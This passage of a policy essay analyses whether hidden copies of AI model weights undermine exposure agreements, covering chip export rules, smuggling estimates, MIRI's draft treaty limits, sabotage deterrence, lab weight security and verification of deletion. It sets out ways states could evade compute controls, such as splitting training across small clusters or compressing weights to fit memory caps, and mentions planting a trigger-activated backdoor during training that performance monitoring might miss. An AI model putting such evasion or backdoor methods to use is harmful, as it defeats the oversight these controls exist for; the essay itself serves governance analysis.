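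American export law adds another obstacle for China. Since November 2023, exporters have needed a license to supply advanced AI chips to any company headquartered in China, even if the chips go to one of its offices abroad. According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) clarified in May 2026 that this requirement was still fully in force. The requirement did not stop Chinese companies from renting chips that a foreign company owned.

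BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule that took effect on November 19, closes much of this gap. It requires a license to supply advanced chips to an overseas data center if the supplier knows the center will provide significant computing power to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. Data centers that already provide such services have 90 days to get a license. The rule exempts the recommendation systems of online shops and social media. BIS says the rule aims to prevent the training and running of advanced models that could support military and intelligence work.

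The threshold for "significant" matters a great deal for hidden copies. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives it as 12 million units of total processing performance, a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it works on. An H100 rates about 15,800, so the threshold equals about 760 H100s, enough for about 1,500 agents on the middle estimate.

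The limit applies to a single data center or to several that share work as one system, so a customer could presumably stay below it by renting smaller blocks in unconnected data centers. This would work poorly for training a frontier model, which needs very large numbers of chips in constant communication, but it would barely affect inference, since each instance can run alone on a couple of servers. The rule therefore hinders training and mass use much more than limited use.

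It may even encourage Chinese developers to send their weights abroad. They might respond by training at home and running their models overseas, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), which summarizes work by the chip industry analysts SemiAnalysis. Copies of Chinese models on foreign servers would then be a normal part of business, so a copy with a military purpose would be harder to pick out. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), by the analysts themselves, adds that Chinese companies can still legally build data centers in the United States and use them from abroad.

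Commercial pressure had reduced the supply before the rule took effect. Downing reported on November 9 that Nvidia was pressing its overseas cloud partners to keep at least 51 percent of their business non-Chinese.

This does little to restrain the United States. The rule also requires licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, but companies with American headquarters or parents are exempt if they report what they send. An American developer could keep copies in its own data centers in many countries, under the control of its own staff.

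### Smuggled chips

A foreign operator cannot switch off chips that a state has smuggled home. *Diversion and resale* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. That would be about a third of the country's AI computing power, and comparable to what the American developer xAI had at the time. The 90 percent confidence range runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

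Epoch AI estimated this figure in two ways. The first started from indictments and press reports about chips diverted from legitimate supply chains. These allegations add up to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, most of them from two cases, and many have not been proven in court. The researchers then allowed for false reports and undetected smuggling, and arrived at a median of about 530,000. The second method multiplied the number of black-market sellers in China by the amount each probably sold, and gave about 700,000. The results overlap, which is somewhat reassuring, but both depend heavily on guesses about what investigators missed. For the first, Epoch AI assumed that investigators had caught anywhere from 10 to 80 percent of the trade.

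Trade statistics also support this. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China, according to a September 2026 analysis listed in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Nanos and colleagues put the total at more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips, which would be about 1.1 million H100s at 1.4 kilowatts each. Their figure is more recent than Epoch AI's and may include chips that arrived in 2026. It relies on private sources and on data that they sell to subscribers, so outsiders can't fully check it.

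Many smuggled chips probably went to commercial companies that run them in large data centers at known locations, so smuggled chips are not necessarily hidden compute. The Chinese government could also use chips made in China for a concealed site. The estimates are more useful for showing how badly outsiders can miscount. The two ends of Epoch AI's range are 1.3 million H100-equivalents apart, enough to fill 130 sites of 10,000 chips. Figures this rough would not reveal a site with 100 chips, which might be all that a search for software flaws needs.

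## What does an exposed training site still restrain?

A hidden site big enough to run a copied model is usually far too small to train a better one. An exposure agreement may therefore still limit the development of new models, even if it does nothing about existing ones. The value of that limit depends on how long a copied model stays useful without a successor and whether its owner can improve it in secret.

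### Why frontier training needs a large site

Developers measure a training run by how many operations (individual multiplications and additions) the chips carry out. DeepSeek-V3, which was near the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10^24 operations. Scher and colleagues assume that an H100 chip works at half its peak speed on 8-bit numbers, or about 10^15 operations per second. They consider this realistic but optimistic. The table applies that speed to sites of different sizes.

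| Operations in the run | 16 H100s | 1,000 H100s | 10,000 H100s | 100,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^22 | 7 days | 2.8 hours | 17 minutes | 2 minutes |
| 10^23 | 73 days | 28 hours | 2.8 hours | 17 minutes |
| 10^24 | 2 years | 12 days | 28 hours | 2.8 hours |
| 10^26 | 200 years | 3.2 years | 4 months | 12 days |
| 10^27 | 2,000 years | 32 years | 3.2 years | 4 months |

The best closed models of 2026 probably took between 10^26 and 10^27 operations to train, though this is a guess because their developers don't publish the figures. A hidden site with 10,000 chips could train a comparable model in four months at the lower figure, but would need more than three years at the higher one. These times cover only the final run, and developers also do a great deal of experimental training beforehand.

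Sites of this size are hard to hide. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk given before the draft treaty came out, Scher (2025) says that one H100 uses about as much electricity as an average home, so 50,000 of them draw as much as a sizable town. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably locate a data center with around 10,000 H100-equivalents. They are unsure about 1,000, and expect the search to become quite difficult below 100. If they are right, rivals can find most of the sites that can train a frontier model, but many of the sites that can run one are too small to find.

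Training also needs fast connections between chips. In a common arrangement, groups of chips work through different parts of the data, and after every step they exchange the corrections they each calculated for the weights. For a model with a trillion weights, at two bytes per correction, each group must send 2 terabytes. This takes about 11 minutes over a 25-gigabit-per-second line. In a run with 100,000 steps, the exchanges alone would take two years, whereas inference needs almost none of this traffic.

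### The thresholds in MIRI's draft treaty

Scher and colleagues wrote their draft treaty at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence for as long as it takes to make it safe, possibly decades. Published in November 2025, the draft limits training by size:

- No training run may exceed 10^24 operations.
- Post-training, which includes any further training of a model older than the treaty, may not exceed 10^23.
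- A run of more than 10^22 needs written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and may use only methods from an approved list.
- Smaller runs need no approval.
- Within 120 days, states must move every cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents into declared facilities, where inspectors monitor it.

The cluster limit follows from the training limits. As the table shows, 16 H100s can reach 10^22 operations in a week but need two years to reach 10^24. Larger clusters could break the rules in a practical amount of time, so the treaty requires them to be inspected.

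Existing models stay in use, including those that took more than 10^24 operations to train, of which there were already 50 to 100 in mid-2025. Many of these have open weights, so Scher and colleagues think it is infeasible to stop people from using them. But they think it is feasible to stop people from changing them much, which is the purpose of the post-training limit.

The draft also contains something close to an exposure agreement. Scher and colleagues say one benefit of gathering chips in a few known facilities is that they are easier to watch, and to strike in a crisis. They acknowledge that keeping the chips also keeps breakout time short. If states destroyed the chips and the factories that make them, a country might need a decade or more to rebuild. Scher and colleagues accept the shorter warning so that people can keep using the AI they have.

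Limits on size would not hold for long if training methods kept improving. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the operations needed to reach a given capability have fallen by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a run that now needs 10^27 operations would need a third as many in a year. The hidden site with 10,000 chips could then finish it in 13 months instead of 3.2 years, and a year later in about four months. The draft therefore bans research into better training methods. Without such a ban, an exposure agreement would restrain hidden training less each year, even if nobody hid more chips.

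### Training spread over many small sites

An evader could get around the 16-chip limit by splitting one training run among many small clusters, each under the limit, and connecting them over the internet. The draft forbids this distributed training by counting chips that work together as one cluster, but if inspectors found one of these small clusters, its owner could deny that it belonged to anything larger.

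MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) describes a researcher's attempt to measure the problem with a simulator, which extrapolates from published experiments to larger networks than anyone has tried. MIRI then tightened the definition of a cluster that states must declare, adding any cluster whose chips have more than 1,280 gigabytes of fast memory in total, the amount in 16 H100s. Fewer chips fit under this limit, so an evader needs five times as many sites and spends nearly twice as much. Training a frontier-scale model would take tens of thousands of sites, and technicians would have to set up and maintain them all.

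MIRI concludes that an evader would be very unlikely to keep such a network secret, but this depends on the rest of the treaty, under which states first track down most existing chips, then reward whistleblowers and allow inspections at short notice. An agreement that only kept declared sites unfortified would include none of these measures, and the number of smuggled chips in China alone is uncertain by more than a million H100-equivalents. Even so, distributed training looks like a slow and expensive way to build a frontier model. It would threaten an exposure agreement more seriously if researchers found ways for the groups of chips to exchange much less data.

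The memory limit is meant to prevent secret training, but it would also make the largest copied models somewhat harder to run in secret. Under the original definition, a small cluster could have 16 H200s, which calculate about as fast as H100s but have more memory. That is enough to hold Kimi K3's 1.56 terabytes. The new definition allows only nine H200s, and Kimi K3 needs 12. The owner could still run it by rounding the weights further, or by keeping some of them in slower memory and accepting a slower model.

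### If a dangerous model already exists

Scher and colleagues write that if someone has already trained a model that could cause catastrophic harm through inference, governments must control inference as well as training. The same applies to a model that can do much of the work of developing AI, because it could find training methods efficient enough to make up for a shortage of chips.

Scher and colleagues expect controls on inference to be more invasive than controls on training. An inspector enforcing a training limit needs to know whether anyone is creating a new model, but enforcing a limit on use requires knowing what people are asking an existing model to do, which may involve business or military secrets. Some AI companies already watch for users who want help with biological weapons, but Scher and colleagues doubt that this monitoring is comprehensive. They also say such checks could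 become impossible if capabilities advance far enough before a treaty takes effect.

In August 2025 they judged that existing models did not obviously meet the second condition, since using them did not seem to bring superintelligence much closer. That judgment is now out of date. In November 2026, Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR), a nonprofit that Anthropic had invited to examine its internal data and interview its staff, estimated that Anthropic's models were getting better at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR's researchers believed that help from AI accounted for much of the speedup, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026).

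Jurkovic (2026), in *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines*, treats METR's report as substantial evidence that superintelligence is less than two years away. That claim goes much further than a doubling of speed at one company, but the doubling is enough to put existing models at least close to the point where, on MIRI's own reasoning, a treaty can't leave their use unrestricted. The weaknesses that Anthropic's and OpenAI's unreleased models found in working cryptography also suggest that models are near that point.

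### How long a copy stays valuable

A copied model will work as well in ten years as it does today, but others may have better models by then. How much this matters depends on what the copy is used for. A state looking for flaws in a rival's software needs to find them before the rival does, so its copy loses much of its value once the rival has a model that is better at finding them. A copy that helps make a known weapon keeps its value for much longer, because the method still works after better models appear.

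Frontier models currently lose their lead quickly. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes a passage in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says that only a few months usually separate the leading American companies, and that Chinese models seldom trail them by more than six months to a year. Amodei has commercial and political reasons to stress how close the race is. But Scher and colleagues at MIRI, which wants the race to stop, reached a similar figure in 2025, estimating that the nearest Chinese company would catch up about six months into an American pause.

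A copy of the best American model would therefore lose its lead over other American models within months, and over Chinese models within about a year. An unreleased model might stay ahead somewhat longer, because its owner has a head start while no one else knows what it can do.

The owner can keep replacing the copy with newer models, so it starts to become outdated only when the exposed site stops producing them. If a rival destroys that site and keeps its own site, the rival's next model will probably overtake the copy within a year. The strongest argument for exposure is that the owner would be left with a working model that falls behind.

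A halt removes this pressure. If nobody may train a better model, a copy made on the day of the halt keeps its rank indefinitely. The same would happen if rivals wrecked each other's training sites.

Under MIRI's limits, the old models might remain the most capable for years even if the research ban failed. Suppose the best copy took 10^26 operations to train, a hundred times the limit for new models. If training methods kept getting three times more efficient each year, it would take a little over four years before a permitted run could match that copy. For a copy that took 10^27 operations, it would take more than six years. Both waits would be longer if the ban worked.

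A halt would also preserve the gaps between countries. A state nine months behind when it signed would have no lawful way to catch up, and so would have good reason to steal a copy of the leader's model. This is less of a problem where the best models have open weights, because everyone's copy is equally good.

Slowing training before any halt would make the copies less dangerous. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) argue in *How to pace the US frontier* that if American companies trained more slowly, Chinese companies would have less capable models to steal or imitate. The same reasoning applies to copies an owner hides, which can only be as good as the models its training sites have finished.

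### Improving a copy after breakout

Post-training is the most direct way to improve a copy, and it takes far less computing than training a new model. With 1,000 H100s, a hidden site could reach the draft treaty's limit of 10^23 operations in a little over a day. Memory may be more of an obstacle. Ordinary training stores several extra numbers with each weight, usually bringing the total to about 16 bytes per weight. Changing every weight of a trillion-parameter model therefore takes roughly 16 terabytes of memory, which is what 200 H100s hold. A site with 100 chips would probably have to train a LoRA instead, the small add-on set of weights, which takes much less memory.

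In much recent post-training, a model attempts tasks that a computer can check, such as programming problems, and learns from the attempts that succeed. Most of the computing can go into the attempts, which are inference, so the owner can spread them over small sites with slow connections. This suits a state hiding its AI work much better than training a new model does. Such post-training works best where a computer can check the answer, so it would help more with finding software flaws than with judging what a foreign government is likely to do.

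The owner can also improve what the copy does without changing the weights, by giving it better instructions and tools or letting it work on a problem for longer. MIRI's draft does not count any of this as training. Scher and colleagues recognize this danger and point to OpenAI's o-series models, which do better with more computing per answer. They worry that a discovery could make inference or post-training much more productive with little warning. In that case, an old copy might become dangerous without any forbidden training.

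The most ambitious plan would be to have the copy do AI research and design its own successor. A hidden site would struggle to do this because experiments require many chips. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, considers the real American advantage over China to be about nine times as much computing power, rather than a few months' lead in research. A hidden site with 10,000 H100s would have about 1.5 percent of the computing power that xAI, just one American developer, had at the end of 2025. It might still produce a good idea that larger laboratories had missed, but it would then need somewhere to train a model that used it. Unless research elsewhere had stopped, the site would probably get its most useful new methods from other people's publications.

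### Anthropic's pretraining delay

In late 2026 Anthropic paused pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training, and continued its other work. An agreement limited to training would require roughly the same. Amodei (2026) announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, an essay published on November 30, that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company wanted time to improve the security of its weights and the model's alignment, meaning how reliably the model acts as people intend. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay.

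EconoTimes' *Anthropic Delays Pretraining for Next Frontier Model Until January* (2026) notes that the delay did not apply to all of the company's research and development. In comments on StanislavKrym's post, one reader asked whether Anthropic might have just finished pretraining other models and would have spent the time on post-training anyway. No public information settles this, though another reader thought an employee would expose a fake pause.

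Amodei called six weeks very substantial in such a close race. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, disagreed the next day. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reported that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, but added that this was probably a slight underestimate.

The figure comes from the group's computer model of how AI speeds up AI research. The forecasters estimate how much the model's milestones are delayed when a developer adopts a given policy. Because many of the inputs are uncertain, the model produces a wide spread of possible delays, and the median is the middle of that spread. For the pretraining delay, the forecasters assumed that other research and development continued.

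Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, applied the same model to another of Amodei's proposals, a waiting period before a company uses each new frontier model for its own research. They explain that the effect is small because researchers keep using their best existing model, which is only slightly behind the new one. The same reasoning probably explains much of the pretraining result. For example, if the missing model would have made research six percent faster, getting it six weeks late would set progress back by about two and a half days.

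The group has also published estimates for other measures. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day waiting period as an experiment, according to *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026), and Amodei's essay proposes 60 to 90 days for the whole industry. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes capping the share of a company's computing power that goes into making AI more capable.

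| Measure | What it postpones | Estimated delay | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| One six-week delay to pretraining | Dangerous capabilities | 2 to 3 days | Lifland |
| 14-day wait for every new model | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait for every new model | Superintelligence | 37 days | Gould and Bostock |
| 60-day wait for every new model | Superintelligence | 126 days | Gould and Bostock |
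| 15 percent cap on computing for capabilities research, from January 2027 | Rapid self-accelerating progress in AI | About a year | Larsen and Dean |

The rows are not strictly comparable. The pretraining delay happens once, while the other measures stay in force. The milestones also differ. All the estimates come from one group's work or model, and Lifland and his colleagues want a much longer slowdown than Anthropic does. No one has yet been able to check the model against a real delay.

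If the estimate is roughly right, a short stop to pretraining, with all other work continuing, gains time equal to only about six percent of its length. A longer stop could gain proportionally more, since post-training and better tools may yield less and less without a new model to work on. Six weeks is too short to test this. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed limits based on how well a model predicts text. He concedes that these limits would miss advances made outside pretraining, as Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) point out in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*.

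Sabotage would do more damage than Anthropic's delay did. Anthropic kept all its chips and could use them for other work, whereas an attack on a large data center would also destroy the chips its owner used for post-training and experiments. The attack would restrain research as well as pretraining, but only if the owner did its research at the exposed site. The narrow form of an exposure agreement covers only sites that train large models, so the owner could move its smaller experiments to a protected data center before any attack.

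## Do surviving copies weaken the threat of sabotage?

Copies kept elsewhere make sabotage much less useful against a finished model than against one still in training. An attacker who wrecks a data center destroys the chips and the power and cooling equipment that the owner needs to train a successor, but the weights survive if a single copy is out of reach. The fewer chips survive, the less the owner can do with those weights.

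### What a strike can and cannot destroy

Even a training run in progress may partly survive. Developers save the state of a long run at intervals, in files called checkpoints, so that a fault doesn't force them to start again. As David Abecassis points out in MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), they could go back to the last good version after sabotage. A checkpoint holds everything that training keeps in memory, up to 16 terabytes for a trillion-parameter model. A 10-gigabit line would carry that in about three and a half hours. An owner who sent a checkpoint off-site every night would lose about a day's progress in an attack, but would still need a large cluster to finish the run.

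Tampering can do damage that copying doesn't undo. Delaney suggests that China might insert hidden malicious behavior into an American model during training, or merely claim to have done so, and that the United States might then be unable to trust the model with sensitive work. Every copy made after the tampering would carry the same flaw, including any kept in a bunker. Older copies would be clean, but to identify them the owner would have to know when the tampering began.

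Abecassis expects developers to notice interference because they track a model's performance closely during pretraining. This monitoring would catch a model that was getting worse, but it might miss one that behaved normally until it met a secret trigger. Covert tampering is therefore a better threat than a missile against a state with many copies, though it is harder to carry out and its success is harder to confirm.

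### An example with 100,000 chips

Suppose a state has 100,000 H100-equivalents and hides 5,000 of them, along with a copy of its best model's weights. Under the broad form of an exposure agreement, the other 95,000 are all at exposed sites. A strike that destroyed all those sites would leave the state with the weights and 5 percent of its computing power.

The narrow form exposes only the sites that train large models. If these sites hold 40,000 chips and protected sites that only run models hold another 55,000, a strike on the training sites would leave 60,000 chips, including 5,000 hidden ones.

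| | Before the strike | After it, broad form | After it, narrow form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 100,000 | 5,000 | 60,000 |
| Agents the chips could run | 200,000 | 10,000 | 120,000 |
| Time to train a model with 10^26 operations | 12 days | 7.6 months | 19 days |
| Time to train a model with 10^27 operations | 4 months | 6.3 years | 6 months |

The agent numbers use the middle estimate of two agents per chip. The training times assume that the surviving chips can work together as one cluster.

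Under the broad form, the strike ends any plan to replace a large research staff, and the state would need months or years to train a new model. But 10,000 agents are plenty for finding software flaws or working on a few scientific problems. Under the narrow form, the state keeps most of its AI service and, if it can connect the protected sites well enough, could train a comparable model in weeks or months. This would violate the agreement, but a state whose training sites have just been bombed is unlikely to comply.

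An attacker who foresaw this would have a reason to hit the protected sites as well. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) want states to learn to tell dangerous projects from acceptable ones, partly to lower the risk to data centers that only serve consumers. The narrow form would make that harder, because chips that serve customers one week could train a successor the next. The figure of 40,000 is arbitrary, and a state with most of its chips at training sites would have more to lose.

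The example also assumes that the strike destroys every exposed chip. If the attacker missed a tenth of those 95,000 chips, the state would have 14,500 left, nearly three times as many as it had hidden. Abecassis mentions that Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only about 11 percent of those it could have reached. A cyberattack with that success rate would leave the state with almost 90,000 chips. Hidden copies and chips make the most difference when the attacker can destroy nearly all the exposed ones.

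### How copies change the incentives

A state almost always has a reason to copy its models early. Copying takes few resources and is allowed unless the agreement forbids it. Hiding chips is a harder decision, since they can't then join the main training cluster or serve customers. In the example, hidden chips reduce the state's peacetime computing power by 5 percent. A secret reserve also discourages an attack only if the rival suspects it exists. Anyone who knows how AI companies operate should at least suspect that the weights are in several places.

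For the rival, the question is how much it loses by waiting until a run is finished and its owner has copied the result. A simple estimate is:

share of the danger that survives a late strike = hidden chips ÷ chips the danger requires (at most 1)

On the middle estimate, 100,000 AI researchers need 50,000 chips, so the 5,000 hidden chips could keep a tenth of them working. A search for software flaws might need only 100 chips, so that danger is not reduced. A strike before the training run ended could have prevented both the research and the search.

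The pressure to strike early is therefore strong only if the rival fears something that a few thousand chips can do and that the owner's older models can't already do. If the rival mainly fears an intelligence recursion, which needs many chips for experiments, it loses little by waiting and can use the time to negotiate. If the pressure is strong, the rival may have to act well before the training run ends, because the 5,000 hidden chips could use a recent checkpoint to finish the last 5 percent of a run of 10^26 operations in about 12 days, provided they were all in one cluster.

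Once the owner has a finished model and somewhere to run it, a rival has reason to doubt that a strike would stop the model from being used. The rival doesn't know how many chips are hidden, and it can't confirm afterwards that the model is out of use. But a rival that only wants to stop the next model can still expect a strike to do that for some time. Copies thus make an attack more tempting shortly before a dangerous model is finished, and less tempting afterwards.

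Surviving copies also affect the kind of threat a rival makes. Abecassis distinguishes deterrence by denial, which makes a project likely to fail, from deterrence by punishment, which threatens enough harm that even a successful project isn't worthwhile. MAIM is meant to work by denial. Abecassis argues that sabotage would probably only delay a project, so to deter it a rival would also have to threaten targets unrelated to AI, at a much higher risk of war. Surviving copies add to that problem because they weaken denial but not punishment.

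### The critics of MAIM

Critics of MAIM have raised several of these doubts, but mostly about sabotage in general. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, question whether strikes would achieve enough, because owners can rebuild data centers or move training elsewhere, and future projects might be underground or spread across many sites. The attacker also risks severe retaliation, since a 2018 US policy document left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. A state that isn't confident of success and fears the response can't make a convincing threat.

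Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM does not depend on retaliation. A rival determined to protect its project would have to spend heavily on hardening, which would slow its research, and its refusal to negotiate would reveal its intentions.

That reply works better for chips than for weights. A bunker for 5,000 chips is expensive, and building it might well look hostile. Copying a file costs almost nothing, and a backup made in case of an attack looks the same as one made in case of a fire. Neither side was discussing backup copies of weights. Wildeford and Delaney's doubts about strikes concern the ability to continue training, and they mention weights only when discussing theft.

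Abecassis's point about saved versions is more relevant, although it too concerns resuming development rather than using a finished model. In the tabletop exercises Abecassis describes, the American and Chinese teams commonly sabotaged each other's projects, which slowed both sides but never stopped either. Abecassis concedes that the sample is limited, and players in a game don't face real missiles. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that sabotage may not stop a determined state, but think it can still slow the state down and push it toward less dangerous methods. Those benefits don't apply to a model that already exists.

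Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) doubt that the threat would make anyone stop. In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a commentary from the research institute RAND published the same month as the MAIM proposal, they argue that halting AI development is essentially as bad for a state as being attacked, because it loses the program either way. Hendrycks and Khoja again answer that the threat can be useful without preventing superintelligence, since early and limited interventions change how risky each method looks to the other side.

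They could give a better answer by pointing to existing models. A state that stops training can keep running its current models on all 100,000 chips, while a state that waits for the attack keeps only 5,000 chips under the broad form and 60,000 under the narrow one. Stopping therefore leaves the state much better off, especially if much of its economy depends on those models. This advantage is largest under the broad form and disappears if the rival also demands that the state give up the models already in use.

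The RAND commentary also warns that each side would watch the other with near-paranoid intensity, producing a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Arnold (2025) explains in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* that a state might see its rival stockpiling chips for an ordinary cloud service, mistake this for a bid for superintelligence and attack. It might also miss a real breakthrough, because better algorithms leave fewer visible signs than new buildings. Arnold's example is DeepSeek's R1 model, which surprised senior American officials in January 2025. If each side expects the other to attack as soon as it looks close to success, each has a reason to attack first.

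Hendrycks and Khoja agree that poor visibility makes conflict more likely, but say that any race to superintelligence would have this problem. They think MAIM reduces it by giving states a reason to accept inspections. Arnold's argument is about observing progress and does not address copies. Copies would add another kind of error, in which a state destroys its rival's data centers and wrongly concludes that the rival can no longer use its best model.

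Abecassis also argues that a recursion could finish before rivals identified it and responded, and would prefer much earlier red lines, such as limits on making advanced chips or on gathering them in data centers. Hendrycks and Khoja respond that most projections have recursion taking months to years to reach superintelligence, which leaves plenty of time for sabotage. They add that the same inspections could support earlier red lines if a recursion turned out to be too fast.

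A rival with months to act may be able to stop a recursion, but that is not enough time to contain the models it has already produced. An attack in the sixth month would prevent the seventh month's model, but a copy of the sixth month's might already be in a bunker. Abecassis's earlier red lines handle this better because limits on chips restrain both training and the use of any copies, whenever the owner made them.

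Some researchers at RAND would abandon the idea of keeping AI projects vulnerable. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr proposes that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI while hiding, dispersing and hardening their own. Mazarr argues that each side's certainty that it could retaliate after a first strike kept the nuclear peace, and that MAIM reverses this logic by making first strikes routine. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) likewise proposes deterring conflict by making the AI ecosystem more resilient.

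On this view, a protected copy is useful because a state that knows it will still have its best model after an attack can wait out a false alarm. Mazarr's case depends on superintelligence arriving in many small and uneven steps, so that no single advance lets one country dominate the rest. If one model did give its owner that power, protecting it from sabotage would leave other countries with no remedy short of war.

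### When the rival has a copy too

A rival that has stolen the model has less reason to attack the site that produced it. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang list the theft of weights among covert acts of sabotage and consider it implausible that a laboratory could secure itself against a superpower. A commenter defending MAIM below Wildeford and Delaney's essay explains that theft might count as sabotage, even though it damages nothing, because the gap between a state's AI and its rival's endangers the state, and a stolen copy narrows that gap.

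Wildeford and Delaney use the same fact against MAIM. They think China could very likely steal an American model if it wanted to, and that theft could keep it competitive even if its own developers fell behind, so there might be no dominant power to deter. Delaney's later review adds that theft keeps a laggard competitive only while it can continue stealing deep into a period of rapid AI progress. In such a period, a copy stolen in March might be far behind by June.

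Theft also has a benefit that neither side discusses. A state can test a stolen model to learn what its rival's hidden copies can do, and can use it to find and fix flaws in its own software before the rival exploits them. A stolen copy is therefore a fairly good defense against the kind of work that a small hidden site does best.

Copying the weights is a weaker remedy where the number of chips matters. Delaney notes that China's shortage of computing power might keep it from competing even with identical models. Suppose the rival has a ninth as many chips as the leader in the example, which is roughly Parrack's estimate of the gap between China and the United States. The rival could run about 22,000 agents with the stolen model, compared with the leader's 200,000.

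A strike under the broad form would reverse that order, since the leader would have only 10,000 left. Theft can therefore make an attack either more or less tempting. A rival that has stolen the model could come out ahead by attacking, whereas one without it could only weaken the leader. The leader could strike back, and the agreement would have left the rival's sites exposed too. Theft seems more likely to calm a rival that wants security than one that wants to win.

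Rivals can get some of the same benefit without breaking in by using distillation, which means training their own model on the answers of a better one. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports that US agencies accused six Chinese companies of doing this on a large scale with the American models Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok. Distillation requires access to the better model's answers, so it does little to help a rival catch up with a model that its developer has kept to itself, and the rival would need the weights to do that.

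### How well laboratories protect their weights

The usual scale for this kind of security comes from a 2024 RAND report on securing model weights. Thiergart (2025) describes its five levels in *Security*, a talk given that May. A laboratory at level 1 can keep out amateurs, and one at level 3 can withstand criminal syndicates and some threats from its own staff. Level 5 is for a laboratory that state hackers have made a priority target. Thiergart informally estimated that most leading laboratories were completing level 2 and moving toward level 3, and that a few had begun some of the work for level 4.

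By the end of 2026, the two best-known laboratories, OpenAI and Anthropic, had still not reached a security level that would stop a capable state. On December 4, the Financial Times reported on security reviews of both companies. According to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*, two people familiar with the matter put them at or just below level 3. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, an essay from earlier that year, also places the leading companies at about that level. It describes how, in April 2026, unauthorized users reached Anthropic's Mythos Preview model through access the company had given a contractor. They could use the model, which is much less serious than taking its weights, but Anthropic had meant to restrict it to selected organizations.

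If Thiergart's estimate was right, these companies have gained perhaps one level in a year and a half. Thiergart, who co-leads a task force that wants American laboratories to have the option of level 5 by about 2028, expects this to be very difficult. Level 5 may require cutting systems off from outside networks, and the talk leaves open whether a laboratory at that level could run its models for customers at all. Many of the industry's technical staff are foreign citizens, and American security clearances take too long for companies that are racing each other.

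For now, a capable state has a reasonable chance of stealing the models it most fears, and theft probably lowers the pressure to attack. Better security would remove that alternative. Hendrycks and Khoja write that a country with a weak AI program, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their best models. This is an uncomfortable argument for leaving weights poorly protected, and doing so has serious drawbacks. Thiergart points out that a thief can strip out the developer's safety training, and that the developer loses all control over who uses the model.

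Thiergart also worries about the theft of training methods, which can be harder to prevent because a valuable idea may fit in a few lines of code. With a stolen method, a rival can match the leader's current model and also improve its own models. It can also learn from the method how to sabotage the leader's project more effectively.

Storing copies at more sites so that some survive an attack makes theft easier. Each site needs its own guards, trusted staff and secure machines, and a thief has to get into only one site. A state can reduce this risk by encrypting stored copies and keeping the keys elsewhere, but it has to decrypt the weights to use them. The sites that are ready to run the model immediately are the most exposed to theft, though they are also the most useful after a strike.

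## Can inspectors find or count copies of weights?

Inspectors can confirm that a state holds a particular file, but they can't confirm that it holds no other copy. The state can prove possession simply by running the model in front of them, but to prove that no second copy exists, it would have to account for every hard drive in the country and every server it might rent abroad. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues find the same asymmetry throughout arms control. A state can prove that it has a nuclear weapon by detonating one, but showing that it has none takes a great deal of evidence. They consider it extremely difficult to show that nobody has copied a set of data.

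If a state diverts a kilogram of uranium to a secret plant, its declared stock is a kilogram short, and nuclear inspectors who weigh what enters and leaves each facility may notice. Copying model weights leaves the original file complete, so inspectors have no shortfall to look for.

### What supervised deletion would settle

Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, American and Soviet inspectors watched the other side destroy its missiles, so they knew those missiles were gone. Supervised deletion of weights would prove much less, because even if inspectors watched technicians wipe every drive at a declared site, the state would still have its backups elsewhere, including any copy it had made the day before.

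Deleting a model from the machines best able to run it would add almost nothing to breakout time, because somebody could load a copy back in minutes or hours. Deletion would be useful mainly as evidence, since a state that had formally deleted a model would struggle to explain a copy that turned up later. Inspectors would need a record of the original to recognize that copy.

### Checks at declared sites

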